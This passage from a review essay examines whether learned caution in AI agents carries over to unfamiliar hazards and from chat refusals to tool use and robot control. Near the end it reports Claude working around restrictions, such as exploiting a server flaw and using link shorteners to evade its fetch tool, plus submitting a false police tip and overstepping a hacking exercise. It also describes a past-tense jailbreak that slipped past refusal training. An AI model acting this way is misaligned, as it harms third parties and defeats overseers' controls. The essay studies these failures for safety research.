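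The agents also needed enough familiar experience to become cautious. With only 1% of the training digits and some noise in the rewards, they showed no caution, because the networks hadn't learned that asking earns a steady reward. With 10% of the digits, they were even more cautious than with the full set. An inexperienced agent may therefore be the least likely to ask, although it has the most reason to.

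The last test is closer to driving. A car on a small grid earns 1 point for each space it moves forward and loses points for driving through the ditches beside the road. If it hits an obstacle, it loses points equal to twice its speed. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but they appear on the road in the test. The ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious ones drove more slowly, so they hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, because some of their networks had learned that obstacles were bad anywhere.

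But the method doesn't yet handle the snow example that motivated it. It allows for uncertainty about rewards but assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions will change its situation. A driver on snow doesn't know this, because braking no longer stops the car where it used to. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that their version works only in worlds small enough to list every state.

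### What a mentor can guarantee

In these experiments, asking for help earned a fixed reward. Plaut and colleagues proved in a 2025 ICML paper that, with an actual mentor, an agent that asks for help less and less often is in general almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so advice about one doesn't help with the others. An agent that seldom asks for advice must guess in most of them. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal. Over a million steps, an agent that guesses wrong half the time has only about a 4 in a million chance of surviving, even though no single error was very dangerous.

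This result holds even though Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. Let $\mu_t(x, a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ by taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. Then for any other situation $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

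If $L$ is 0.1 and two situations are 0.05 apart, applying the mentor's advice for one situation to the other changes the risk by at most half a percentage point. The proof rules out the patchwork by also requiring that the mentor's policy be learnable. The agent must know the class of policies that the mentor's policy comes from, and that class can't be so flexible that it fits any pattern of actions.

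The agent weighs candidate policies from this class, asks the mentor for advice at random moments to see which policies predict it correctly, and lets one of the better ones propose each action. Before acting, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. Learning the mentor's policy keeps the number of wrong actions small, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each one can be, so the agent's added risk can shrink even as it asks less often.

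The agent does all this without ever observing a penalty, so it can learn without having an accident. But its safety is relative to the mentor's, so if the mentor does something dangerous, the agent may do it too.

A useful agent must get things done as well as avoid catastrophe. In their follow-up on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can do both. They compare the total reward of an agent that is never reset with that of a mentor who starts from the same place. The agent can fall behind by choosing worse actions than the mentor would, or by ending up in worse situations. They show that any method that reliably avoids catastrophe in their sense also limits both losses, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. Since the mentor earns rewards, an agent that stays safe by doing nothing doesn't meet this standard.

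The number of questions is a serious practical problem. It grows with the number of steps $T$ roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if $n$ is 1, but about 534,000 if $n$ is 10. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, though a good summary of it might have far fewer. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent some initial data could improve these figures a great deal.

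The agent must also measure the similarity of situations perfectly. As they point out, this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliarity, which nobody has. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray look almost the same, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, advice about one wouldn't be safe for the other unless the agent's measure of similarity reflected that jump. Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behaviour often changes abruptly in this way.

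### Agents that ask too late

Experiments suggest that existing detectors are much worse than the theorems require. Kenton and colleagues tried ensembles in two settings. The first was a five-by-five grid with one square of lava and one goal, laid out differently each time. Averaging the valuations of nine separately trained agents significantly reduced the share of new layouts in which the agent ended in the lava. So did a "blocker", a classifier trained to veto dangerous moves. But with more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new layouts than the ordinary agent, possibly because the blocker vetoed too many safe moves.

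The second setting was a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. Combining five agents by majority vote or averaging did not significantly reduce falls into lava in this game. Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. On the grid, the dangerous move comes immediately before the accident, whereas in CoinRun the character jumps several steps before landing in the lava and cannot change course in mid-air.

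This is only weak evidence against the view, because voting and averaging don't use disagreement as a reason to stop. When the researchers did use disagreement as a warning, the spread of the agents' valuations after training on ten levels improved predictions of whether the character would fall at the next step. It helped less for falls ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. A warning one step ahead would often come after the character had jumped, when it could prevent a fall only if the human who answered could do something the character couldn't.

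In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask a mentor for help in CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and run on to the wall. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. The researchers tried five ways of measuring the first agent's uncertainty about what to do, and had it ask for help whenever the measure crossed a threshold.

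All five did better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the far wall and the level didn't end, and rarely when it passed the coin. An anomaly detector, which scored how unusual each scene was compared with those in training, did somewhat better when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene. Yet asking at random moments worked about as well as the anomaly detector and clearly better than the uncertainty measures, probably because random asking brought in the mentor earlier.

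To see what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the earlier methods, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The policy given the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and relied on ledges as its cue instead. The agent apparently had no representation of the coin, since it had always found the coin by running right and the coin had never affected its choices.

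The agent here only missed a coin, but an agent could miss a hazard in the same way, because it can't be unsure about something it has learned to ignore.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to decide when to ask for help. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks, and trained more than 2,600 policies. In each case, a novice that had mastered its training tasks faced unfamiliar ones and could hand control to an expert it had never encountered.

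The novice can't practise asking for help on tasks it can already do alone, so Danesh and colleagues simulated a novice that needs help. They trained a weaker copy of the novice on only a few tasks, had the full novice act as the expert, and used the results to choose among candidate policies. This selection method worked fairly well, but no method for learning when to ask was consistently best. The chosen policies still performed substantially worse than near-optimal ones trained on the test tasks, which Danesh and colleagues attribute mainly to the simplicity of the candidate policies.

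### Hazards that look familiar

Yellow marbles, clothing and obstacles in the road all look new, but black ice looks like a wet road, so a detector that compares the view with earlier views won't flag it. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this kind of hazard with a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The robot plans with a world model, a network that predicts what its camera will show after each action. They trained three such models and measured how much their predictions differed. They then changed the simulated world partway through a run, making each change 200 times.

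The table compares each changed run with an identical run without the change. Prediction error is the distance between the block's predicted and true positions. Surprise is the difference between the predicted view and the one the camera then recorded.

| Change | Prediction error | Disagreement | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
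| Sudden shove, at the step when it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the models became much less accurate but agreed with one another more. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. No model could have predicted the shove, which came without warning, but disagreement was still below normal two steps later, when the displaced block was in full view. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes. A robot that asked for help whenever its models disagreed would therefore have asked when the lighting changed and kept going on the slippery floor.

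The three models make the same mistake because they all largely ignore how the block responded to earlier pushes, which is where a slippery floor would show. They rely instead on the speed of the robot's own pusher, which they receive as a number. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help. They trained their three models on a small training budget and studied only one task, but they found that the original, fully trained model ignores the same evidence. The CoinRun agent ignored the coin in a similar way.

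Theory gives only limited reassurance. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an ensemble keeps disagreeing about inputs outside its training data however long training continues. That protects against hazards that change the input in a way the models register, but the slippery floor caused no such change. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the amount of disagreement is also a poor measure of ignorance. The models agree more than their knowledge justifies wherever training fixes their answers. Elsewhere, the size of their disagreement depends on their random starting weights and on a training setting, so a threshold that works for one ensemble may be wrong for another.

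Surprise did rise on the slippery floor, but a robot can measure it only after acting. That is soon enough if the first slip is small, so a robot could push the block lightly before pushing it hard, just as a careful driver brakes gently to test a road that may be icy. It would have to do this routinely, because it couldn't see that a floor was slippery.

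## How new were the hazards in the tests?

Agents that practised across many tasks often had fewer accidents in new ones, but this is evidence of a general sense of danger only if the new tasks contained new hazards. An agent that avoids lava in one maze and then in another may have learned only to avoid lava. The table groups the main reinforcement-learning experiments into four levels by what was new in the test. At level 1, only the goal is new. At level 2, a known hazard appears in a new place or amount. At levels 3 and 4, the kind of hazard is new. The agent can learn from its first contact with the hazard at level 3, but that contact is irreversible at level 4.

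| Experiment | What was new in the test | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Grbic and Risi (2020), evolved instincts | The goal, with the same no-go areas in every task | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, running robot | The target speed, with the same speed limit | 1 |
| Grbic and Risi (2021), transferred instinct | The task and the positions of the hazards | 2 |
| Moeini and colleagues (SCARED), grid and navigation | Where hidden obstacles tend to be | 2 |
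| Luo and colleagues (MESA), damaged robots | The damage to a joint, and so which movements end in a fall | 2 |
| Kenton and colleagues, lava grid | The layout of the lava | 2 |
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues, driving | Obstacles on the road instead of in the ditches | 2 |
| Kwon and colleagues, diabetes | The patient's body, and so which doses do harm | 2 |
| Grau-Moya and colleagues, marbles | A colour of marble absent from all training | 3 |

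In the tests with damaged robots and diabetes patients, the harm was a fall or a dangerous blood sugar level, which the training had covered throughout. One could still argue for a higher grade, since some actions that were safe in training became harmful in the test.

Level 2 is still a real test, because an agent that had only memorised SCARED's training layout would do badly. However, SCARED's agents have to hit some hidden obstacles before they can avoid the rest, which would be fatal if the obstacles were cliffs.

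Only the marble experiment reached level 3, and none of the experiments reached level 4. In the marble experiment, the agents carried over an expectation that new things are good or bad, since they had no way to tell from the task whether a yellow marble was harmful.

### What the proofs assume

A proof doesn't avoid this problem. It holds for every task that meets its conditions, but those conditions always include some connection between the new task and the training tasks, and the safety comes from that connection.

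Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that faces one task after another, each with its own limit on harm. After each task, an outer loop improves the policy with which the agent starts the next. In the simplest version of their result, where the outer loop learns the best policy for each task once it is over, the average overspending across $T$ tasks satisfies

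$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(J_t - d_t\right) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^2}\right)$$

Here $J_t$ is the expected cost of the policy the agent ends up with in task $t$, $d_t$ is the limit, and $M$ is the number of learning steps per task. The $O$ means the bound omits constant factors. $D$ measures how far the best policies for the different tasks lie from a shared starting point, and it is zero if the tasks are identical. As the number of tasks $T$ grows, $\log T / T$ shrinks towards zero and only $D$ is left. The similarity of the tasks therefore limits how much experience can help.

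The bound also applies only to the average over tasks. If the agent finishes nine tasks 1 point under the limit and a tenth 9 points over it, its average is exactly at the limit. The bound can therefore hold even if the agent exceeds the limit in an unusual task, which is where a new hazard would be.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* offers a stronger guarantee for a single new task. The agent first practises in a simulator, where accidents are allowed, on enough sample tasks that nearly any task from the same distribution is close to one of them. It learns a good policy for each sample task and one further policy, $\pi_s$, that is safe in all of them. In the new task it starts with $\pi_s$ alone and gradually mixes in a more rewarding candidate, $\pi_l$:

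$$\pi = (1 - \alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_l$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero as long as the results match the simulator's predictions. If they don't match, the agent discards the candidate and tries another. With high probability, every mixture it uses stays within the safety limit.

Safety here depends on two assumptions. The new task must come from the training distribution, and there must be a single policy that is safe in every possible task, with a margin to spare. For self-driving cars, the second assumption would mean that one way of driving avoids all collisions everywhere. This comes close to assuming the general caution in question, since a policy that is safe in every task is already a form of it.

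The agent randomly picks one of the two policies at the start of each attempt and follows it to the end. Suppose a score of zero or more counts as safe, $\pi_s$ scores 0.2, and the candidate could score as low as −1. The mixture is safe on average as long as the candidate's probability $\alpha$ is at most one sixth, because $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.2 - \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1 = 0$. At that limit, the agent follows a policy that may be dangerous in one attempt out of six, which is acceptable if the hazard causes only scratches and dents but not if first contact with it is fatal.

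A wider training distribution makes the first assumption easier to meet but takes more samples to cover. If 10 samples are enough to cover tasks that vary evenly in one respect, tasks that vary in six respects need about a million. The agent must then try so many candidates in the new task that its practice in the simulator helps little.

In the method of Li and colleagues, safety depends on the agent's belief about which task it is facing. The agent begins with a probability $b(z)$ for each task $z$ in the training distribution and updates it after each observation $o$ by Bayes' rule:

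$$b_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{P_z(o)\, b(z)}{\sum_{z'} P_{z'}(o)\, b(z')}$$

$P_z(o)$ is the probability of that observation in task $z$. Suppose a robot trained on dry and wet floors starts out 90% sure that a floor is dry, and then it slips. If slips happen on 1% of steps on dry floors and 30% on wet ones, its belief that the floor is wet rises from 10% to $0.03 / (0.03 + 0.009)$, or about 77%, so it sensibly becomes more cautious. But if the floor is icy and the training included no ice, its belief in ice starts at zero, and by this formula it stays at zero however often the robot slips. The robot then estimates its own safety as if the floor must be either dry or wet.

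In practice, a neural network replaces the exact calculation, and it might treat ice like a very wet floor. That could be good enough, but the proofs do not cover it.

### When a person writes the rules

In some studies, a person specifies what is dangerous. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, compare their method to the way parents expose a child to gradually riskier situations. A person writes each safety rule as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states connected by arrows. The machine moves along an arrow to another state whenever the agent meets something with a relevant label, such as "lava". The agent receives a penalty if the machine reaches a state from which the rule can no longer be satisfied.

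In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, the first rules forbid contact with lava and with creepers, a kind of monster. A later rule allows contact with lava once the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge. Another allows contact with creepers once the agent has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table, where it could make a sword. These later rules also discourage over-caution, because they stop penalising contact once the agent is equipped for it. Agents that had learned under earlier rules adapted to new ones with few examples and close to the minimum number of violations. Omi and colleagues also applied the method to a first-person shooting game and to fine-tuning a language model.

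This is good evidence that a habit of respecting one rule helps an agent to learn the next. But the new rules concern the same lava and creepers, so the hazards themselves are at level 1 or 2. Omi and colleagues assume that somebody knows in advance which elements are unsafe and that the agent can detect them. If the grid contained quicksand that nobody had labelled, the machine would never reach a penalised state and the agent would learn nothing about the quicksand. A parent's lessons are useful partly because children apply them to dangers their parents never mentioned, and the method doesn't provide for that.

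### From one patient to nine others

The diabetes study tests learned safety when only the amount of a known danger changes. An agent recommends insulin doses and meals to a simulated patient, who may not follow the advice. Kwon and colleagues covered three forms of treatment (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, they trained each of eight algorithms on one patient and tested it on nine others. The new patients differed in traits that the agent couldn't observe, such as how strongly insulin affects them. Each training run simulated one day, and the tests simulated seven.

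Their main measure is the share of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. For seven of the eight algorithms, this share fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points with the new patients. The average drop was about 10 points, or two and a half hours a day. CPO, a widely used algorithm, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The researchers had aimed for more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index. All seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients but neither target on the new ones. The eighth already performed poorly on its training patients, with only 37% of time in range.

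So learned safety can weaken noticeably at level 2, well before the hazards become new in kind. The study isn't evidence against practising across many tasks, though, because each agent practised on just one patient. Training the same algorithms on five or fifty patients would show how quickly the gap closes.

A shield made of fixed rules often made matters worse. It responded to high blood sugar with large doses of insulin, which caused low blood sugar. It then recommended food, and the cycle repeated with wider swings. The predictive shield, which used a model refitted to each patient's recent readings, did better. With it, CPO kept blood sugar in range 95% of the time in type 2 patients with pumps. But Kwon and colleagues warn that the predictions could fail after events such as an unannounced meal or acute stress.

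### Rearranged rooms

Two robot studies from November 2026 come closer to testing new kinds of hazard. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) rearranged ordinary objects so that a normally harmless action became dangerous. For example, a robot told to clear a desk can usually pick up a book safely, but if a heavy object is standing on the book, lifting it makes the object fall. Each trap has a control layout that looks just as unusual but is harmless, such as one with the heavy object beside the book.

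The five robot-control systems tested completed 81% to 96% of the tasks in normal layouts. They set off 79% to 93% of the traps, but had accidents in at most 1.4% of the control layouts. They mostly made the same movements whatever the layout. Ten human volunteers each judged 30 scenes from a picture and the instruction, and were right about 96% of the time.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which takes images as well as text, to act as a guard. It learned from pictures of scenes, each paired with a proposed action and a description of the result. When it predicts harm, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again.

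To test the guard on hazards it had not trained on, the researchers asked GPT-5 to invent some, without showing it their list of trap types or the training data. They kept two of these hazards: an object in the gap of a drawer that falls when the robot opens the drawer, and an object in the path of a door that the robot is pushing. They fixed the robots, the guard and its threshold before the test, and ran each of three robots 20 times per hazard. The share of runs that ended in harm fell from 84% (101 of 120) without the guard to 24% (29 of 120) with it.

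With the guard, successes in the safe versions of the same tasks fell from 76 to 67 out of 120. Chance could account for a drop of that size, but all three robots showed it. A robot that the guard blocks in a trap scene counts as safe even if it doesn't finish the job, so the results don't show how often it found a safe way to finish.

The same guard did better in easier tests on the same three robots. With the guard in place, about 8% of traps still caused harm across the whole benchmark, and about 9% did on layouts left out of the guard's training. On GPT-5's hazards the figure was 24%, although without the guard the robots were no more accident-prone there than in the easier tests. The guard's caution therefore weakened as the hazards became less like its training examples, but most of it remained.

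Liu and colleagues claim only "task-instance transfer", because the door hazard works like one of the training categories, in which a moving part hits a nearby object. The drawer hazard is also rather similar to the category in which something loses its support and falls. Neither is a new kind of hazard, so both belong at level 2.

We also don't know how much of the guard's success came from its training. On two of the robots, the same model without any training on traps cut harm from about 86% to 26% of trap scenes. But success in safe scenes also fell, from about 89% to 59%, whereas the trained guard kept it at 82%. So the untrained model already had much of the relevant knowledge, and training mainly taught it to tell dangerous layouts from safe ones. The researchers ran GPT-5's hazards with the trained guard and with no guard, but not with an untrained one, so we can't say how much of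 that ability carried over to those hazards.

### Judging a robot's next move

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a small trained detector with ten frontier models that had no special training. Each of the 300 questions shows the views from a robot's cameras and lists its movements for about the next second. Each system has to say whether the movements will cause harm, such as a collision or a dropped object. When the researchers carried out the movements in a simulator, a third of them caused harm.

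The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe movements allowed. A judge that always answers "dangerous" gets 50%, no better than random guessing. The best frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 73.0%. The trained detector scored 94.5%, catching 94 of the 100 hazards and wrongly flagging 10 of the 200 safe movements.

Part of this gap has nothing to do with caution, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that general knowledge of danger is a poor substitute for training on specific hazards. The models received the movements as lists of numbers. When the numbers gave the distance and direction in which a single arm would move, seven of the ten models scored above 88% at recognising collisions. When the numbers were target angles for the joints of two arms, most models missed most of the collisions. They may have understood that hitting a table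 is bad but been unable to work out that an arm would hit it.

The knife questions show a failure of caution itself. The robot makes the same cut in each question, and only the position of a person's hand changes. Eight of the ten models caught every dangerous cut, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones. Those seven were reacting to the knife rather than to the position of the hand.

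The detector's advantage also depended heavily on the tasks being familiar. Over three training runs, it averaged 94.2% on the benchmark but 75.9% on four tasks it had not been trained on. Shan and colleagues then gave the three best frontier models more help, including predicted images of the outcome, a drawing of the arm's path, the rules for what counts as harm, and a few worked examples. On 200 questions from the unfamiliar tasks, GPT-6-Astra scored 74.4% with this help, and a version of the detector scored 77.0%. GPT-6-Astra caught 43 of the 57 hazards, compared with the detector's 36, but flagged 27% of the safe movements as hazardous, three times the detector's rate.

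The two approaches were thus almost equally accurate on new tasks. The accuracy the detector gained from training on particular hazards was mostly limited to the training tasks, as Slutzky and colleagues would predict. The frontier models, with their broader knowledge, lost less accuracy on unfamiliar tasks but had been less accurate to start with. The detector still helped on unfamiliar tasks. When it could stop the robot before a dangerous movement, the share of runs with an accident fell from 29.8% to 17.3%, compared with a fall from 27.0% to 10.8% on familiar tasks.

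### What a level 4 test would need

A test at level 4 needs a kind of hazard that appeared nowhere in the agent's training. For an agent trained in a simulator, researchers can check this by listing what the simulator contained. For a language model, they would probably have to invent the hazard, because human writing describes most real ones. A game world with its own plants, materials and physics would be enough, and agents could die there without hurting anyone.

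The agent's first contact with a hazard has to end the run, and no later run may benefit from it. Researchers can start again with a fresh copy of the agent, as long as it has no record of what happened to earlier copies and nobody adjusts it between runs. Someone other than the agent's developers should design the hazards, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.

A test must also include some clue to the danger, or surviving is a matter of luck. To use the clue, the agent should need a general idea of danger, not just remember this particular hazard. For example, an unfamiliar plant might be surrounded by dead insects. A matched scene would show the same plant with live insects feeding on it and something worth collecting underneath. An agent that avoided the plant in both scenes would survive but fail the test.

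Finally, the test needs many kinds of hazard, because running the same one many times mostly measures how an agent handles that one. EnvTrap's 120 runs with new hazards covered only two kinds. If an agent survived 20 independently chosen kinds of hazard, its true death rate on such hazards could still plausibly be as high as 14%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the agent would have to survive about 300 kinds.

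## Does refusal learned in conversation carry over to action?

A language model with a cautious disposition should refuse a harmful request whether it is answering in chat or controlling a tool or a robot arm. A model that has only learned to write refusals may carry out the request when it calls for action rather than a written answer.

Even within conversation, refusal transfers unevenly. Developers can't train on every phrasing of every harmful request, so they rely on models to extend their refusals to new ones. Models largely do, even in languages absent from the refusal training. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that simply putting a harmful request in the past tense often got past the refusal training of the leading models of the time. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests in the past tense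 fixed the problem, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

### From chat to tools

Gupta and colleagues found the gap between chat and tool use by testing 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared in three versions: one in plain chat, one with tools available, and one with tools and more pressing language. The tools could perform tasks such as retrieving a patient's record or filing a document with a regulator. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

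Urgent language raised the share of refused requests that still led to an unsafe call from 52% to 66% in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the largest gap in the study, and from 29% to 35% in Mistral-7B. It didn't widen the gap in the other three models.

These rates are easier to interpret when compared with the rates for harmful requests that the models had *not* refused in chat. The last column of the table gives those rates, calculated from the published totals for ordinary wording.

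| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call on a request that it refused in chat. Llama and Gemma made unsafe calls about half as often on these requests, but Qwen made them only slightly less often. Some of the refusal therefore seems to have carried over, although part of the difference may be because some requests were more blatant than others in any setting.

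Command-R's low rates are partly due to its passivity. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but it also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. For each of the five models, at least 73% of the tool calls made on harmful requests were unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a pattern of activity inside the models that earlier research had linked to refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when the model was choosing an action than when it was answering in chat. Restoring it to its chat level reversed between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. At least 80% of the remaining calls were still unsafe.

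The study's prompts with tools also had different wording, since they named the tools to use, so some of the gap may be another failure to transfer across wordings. The models are also fairly old and, apart from Llama, fairly small, but larger commercial models have shown the same kind of gap. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes misuse that was rare or absent in text but appeared when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in that setting.

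### From chat to a robot arm

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five unsafe instructions for a two-armed robot. Four of the instructions sound ordinary and are dangerous only because of the objects involved. Following them means putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium power bank in a pot of water, or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The fifth tells the model to stab "the thing that's not the bread", and the other object on the table is a baby doll.

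The researchers kept the models and tasks the same and changed only how the model responded. These are the refusal rates in text and in a simulation of the robot:

| What the model had to do | Refused |
|---|---|
| Give a user step-by-step instructions | 73% |
| Describe its plan, after learning that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program that moves the robot | 25% |
| Direct the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
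| Direct the grippers, with the objects also named in the prompt | 18% |
| Set the angles of the robot's joints, using camera images | 19% |

Refusals drop most between describing a plan for the robot and carrying it out. Models that learned they were controlling a robot refused more often than models advising a user, so the idea of physical action doesn't by itself make them careless. With the same list of objects in the prompt, the models refused to plan the burner, toaster and power-bank tasks in 172 of 210 attempts but never refused to perform them, so failure to identify the objects doesn't fully explain the drop.

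Six of the models then controlled a real robot and refused 18% of the 612 trials in which they directed the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text and GPT-6 Sol had refused 76%, but neither refused any of their 201 trials on the robot. Three of the models also set the joint angles directly and refused 41% of 252 such trials. Part of this higher rate came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its toaster trials because it couldn't check that the toaster was unplugged and cool. That caution is useful, but the model didn't show it when directing the grippers.

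The refusals also didn't match the danger. In the gripper trials on the real robot, the doll accounted for 70 of roughly 110 refusals, although stabbing a doll injures no one. The models refused only 8 of 254 trials with the burner or the power bank, and none of 120 with the toaster. In half of the doll refusals, the model stopped because the doll might be a real infant, which is a sensible reason. Still, the models seem to have reacted more to scenes that looked violent than to actions that could cause a fire or an explosion.

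The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern with the doll. They complied with all 20 requests for written instructions to stab it, but stabbing it was one of only two tasks that any model refused when directing the simulated grippers. Refusal in text is therefore an unreliable guide to refusal in action, since models can refuse in either one and comply in the other.

Each task had only one wording, and each model attempted it only five times in each simulated setting, so the rates for individual models are rough. All five tasks were also unsafe. Without harmless versions, such as an empty pot on the burner, we can't tell how many of the refusals in text came from judging the danger and how many from general reluctance.

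### When training on text alone was enough

These studies tested models as their developers had released them. *Before Retrieval Begins* tests whether additional refusal training in text changes what a model does with a tool. The researchers trained seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. The training examples contained no tool calls. The test used 296 other harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page that the model could fetch.

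The training clearly carried over in three of the models, though each still fetched the page for more than a quarter of harmful requests. The share of harmful requests on which Mistral-Nemo-12B fetched the page fell by 61.5 percentage points, from about 90% to about 28%. It fell by 54.8 points for Hermes-3, from about 84% to about 30%, and by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from about 70% to about 51%. The models still fetched the page for 95% to 99% of harmless requests, so they hadn't simply stopped using the tool.

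Refusal did not transfer cleanly in the other four models. The smallest Llama model made fewer harmful calls but also stopped fetching the page for about a fifth of harmless requests. Two models no longer used the tool even for harmless requests, and one produced strings of repeated tool-call symbols. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same settings for all of them, so a different run or better settings might have changed any of these results, including the three successes.

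These findings are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues. Released models have already had refusal training, and they use tools less on harmful requests than on harmless ones. More such training can reduce harmful use further, but much of it remains. The tool here was also an easy case, since fetching a page changes nothing in the world. Nobody has shown that refusals learned in text would prevent a harmful payment or robot arm movement equally well.

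Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to think that these models respond to more than alarming words. The researchers rewrote 147 of the harmful requests, changing either the topic to a neutral one or what the user wanted to do with it. Changing the topic shifted the rate of tool calls by an average of 8 points, and changing the requested action shifted it by 19. When the topic stayed the same but the user had a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time. The exact numbers are uncertain because the rewrites sometimes made requests less natural. Still, a model that reacts to a request's purpose has a better basis for caution in new settings than one that reacts to its vocabulary.

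A model can make few tool calls and still give harmful answers. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, far less than any other model, but it gave a harmful answer from memory on another 60%.

### Claude on real websites

A model can also do harm while carrying out a harmless request. There is nothing to refuse at the start, so it has to notice during the work that its next step is one it shouldn't take. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did not stop at that point. In some, it worked around a restriction. It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own page-fetching tool. In others, it submitted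 sensitive forms on real websites.

Anderson (2026) reports the best-known case in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performing them. On a Philadelphia police page, it submitted a tip saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The harm came from the model treating a real form as practice material, not from any request to lie to the police.

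Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not publish how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. The report therefore shows that these failures happen but not how often, since even a model that stopped correctly in thousands of other cases could have produced the same list.

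In a related set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. It is unusual for a model to be instructed to attack something, so this rate is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

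### Why a model goes ahead

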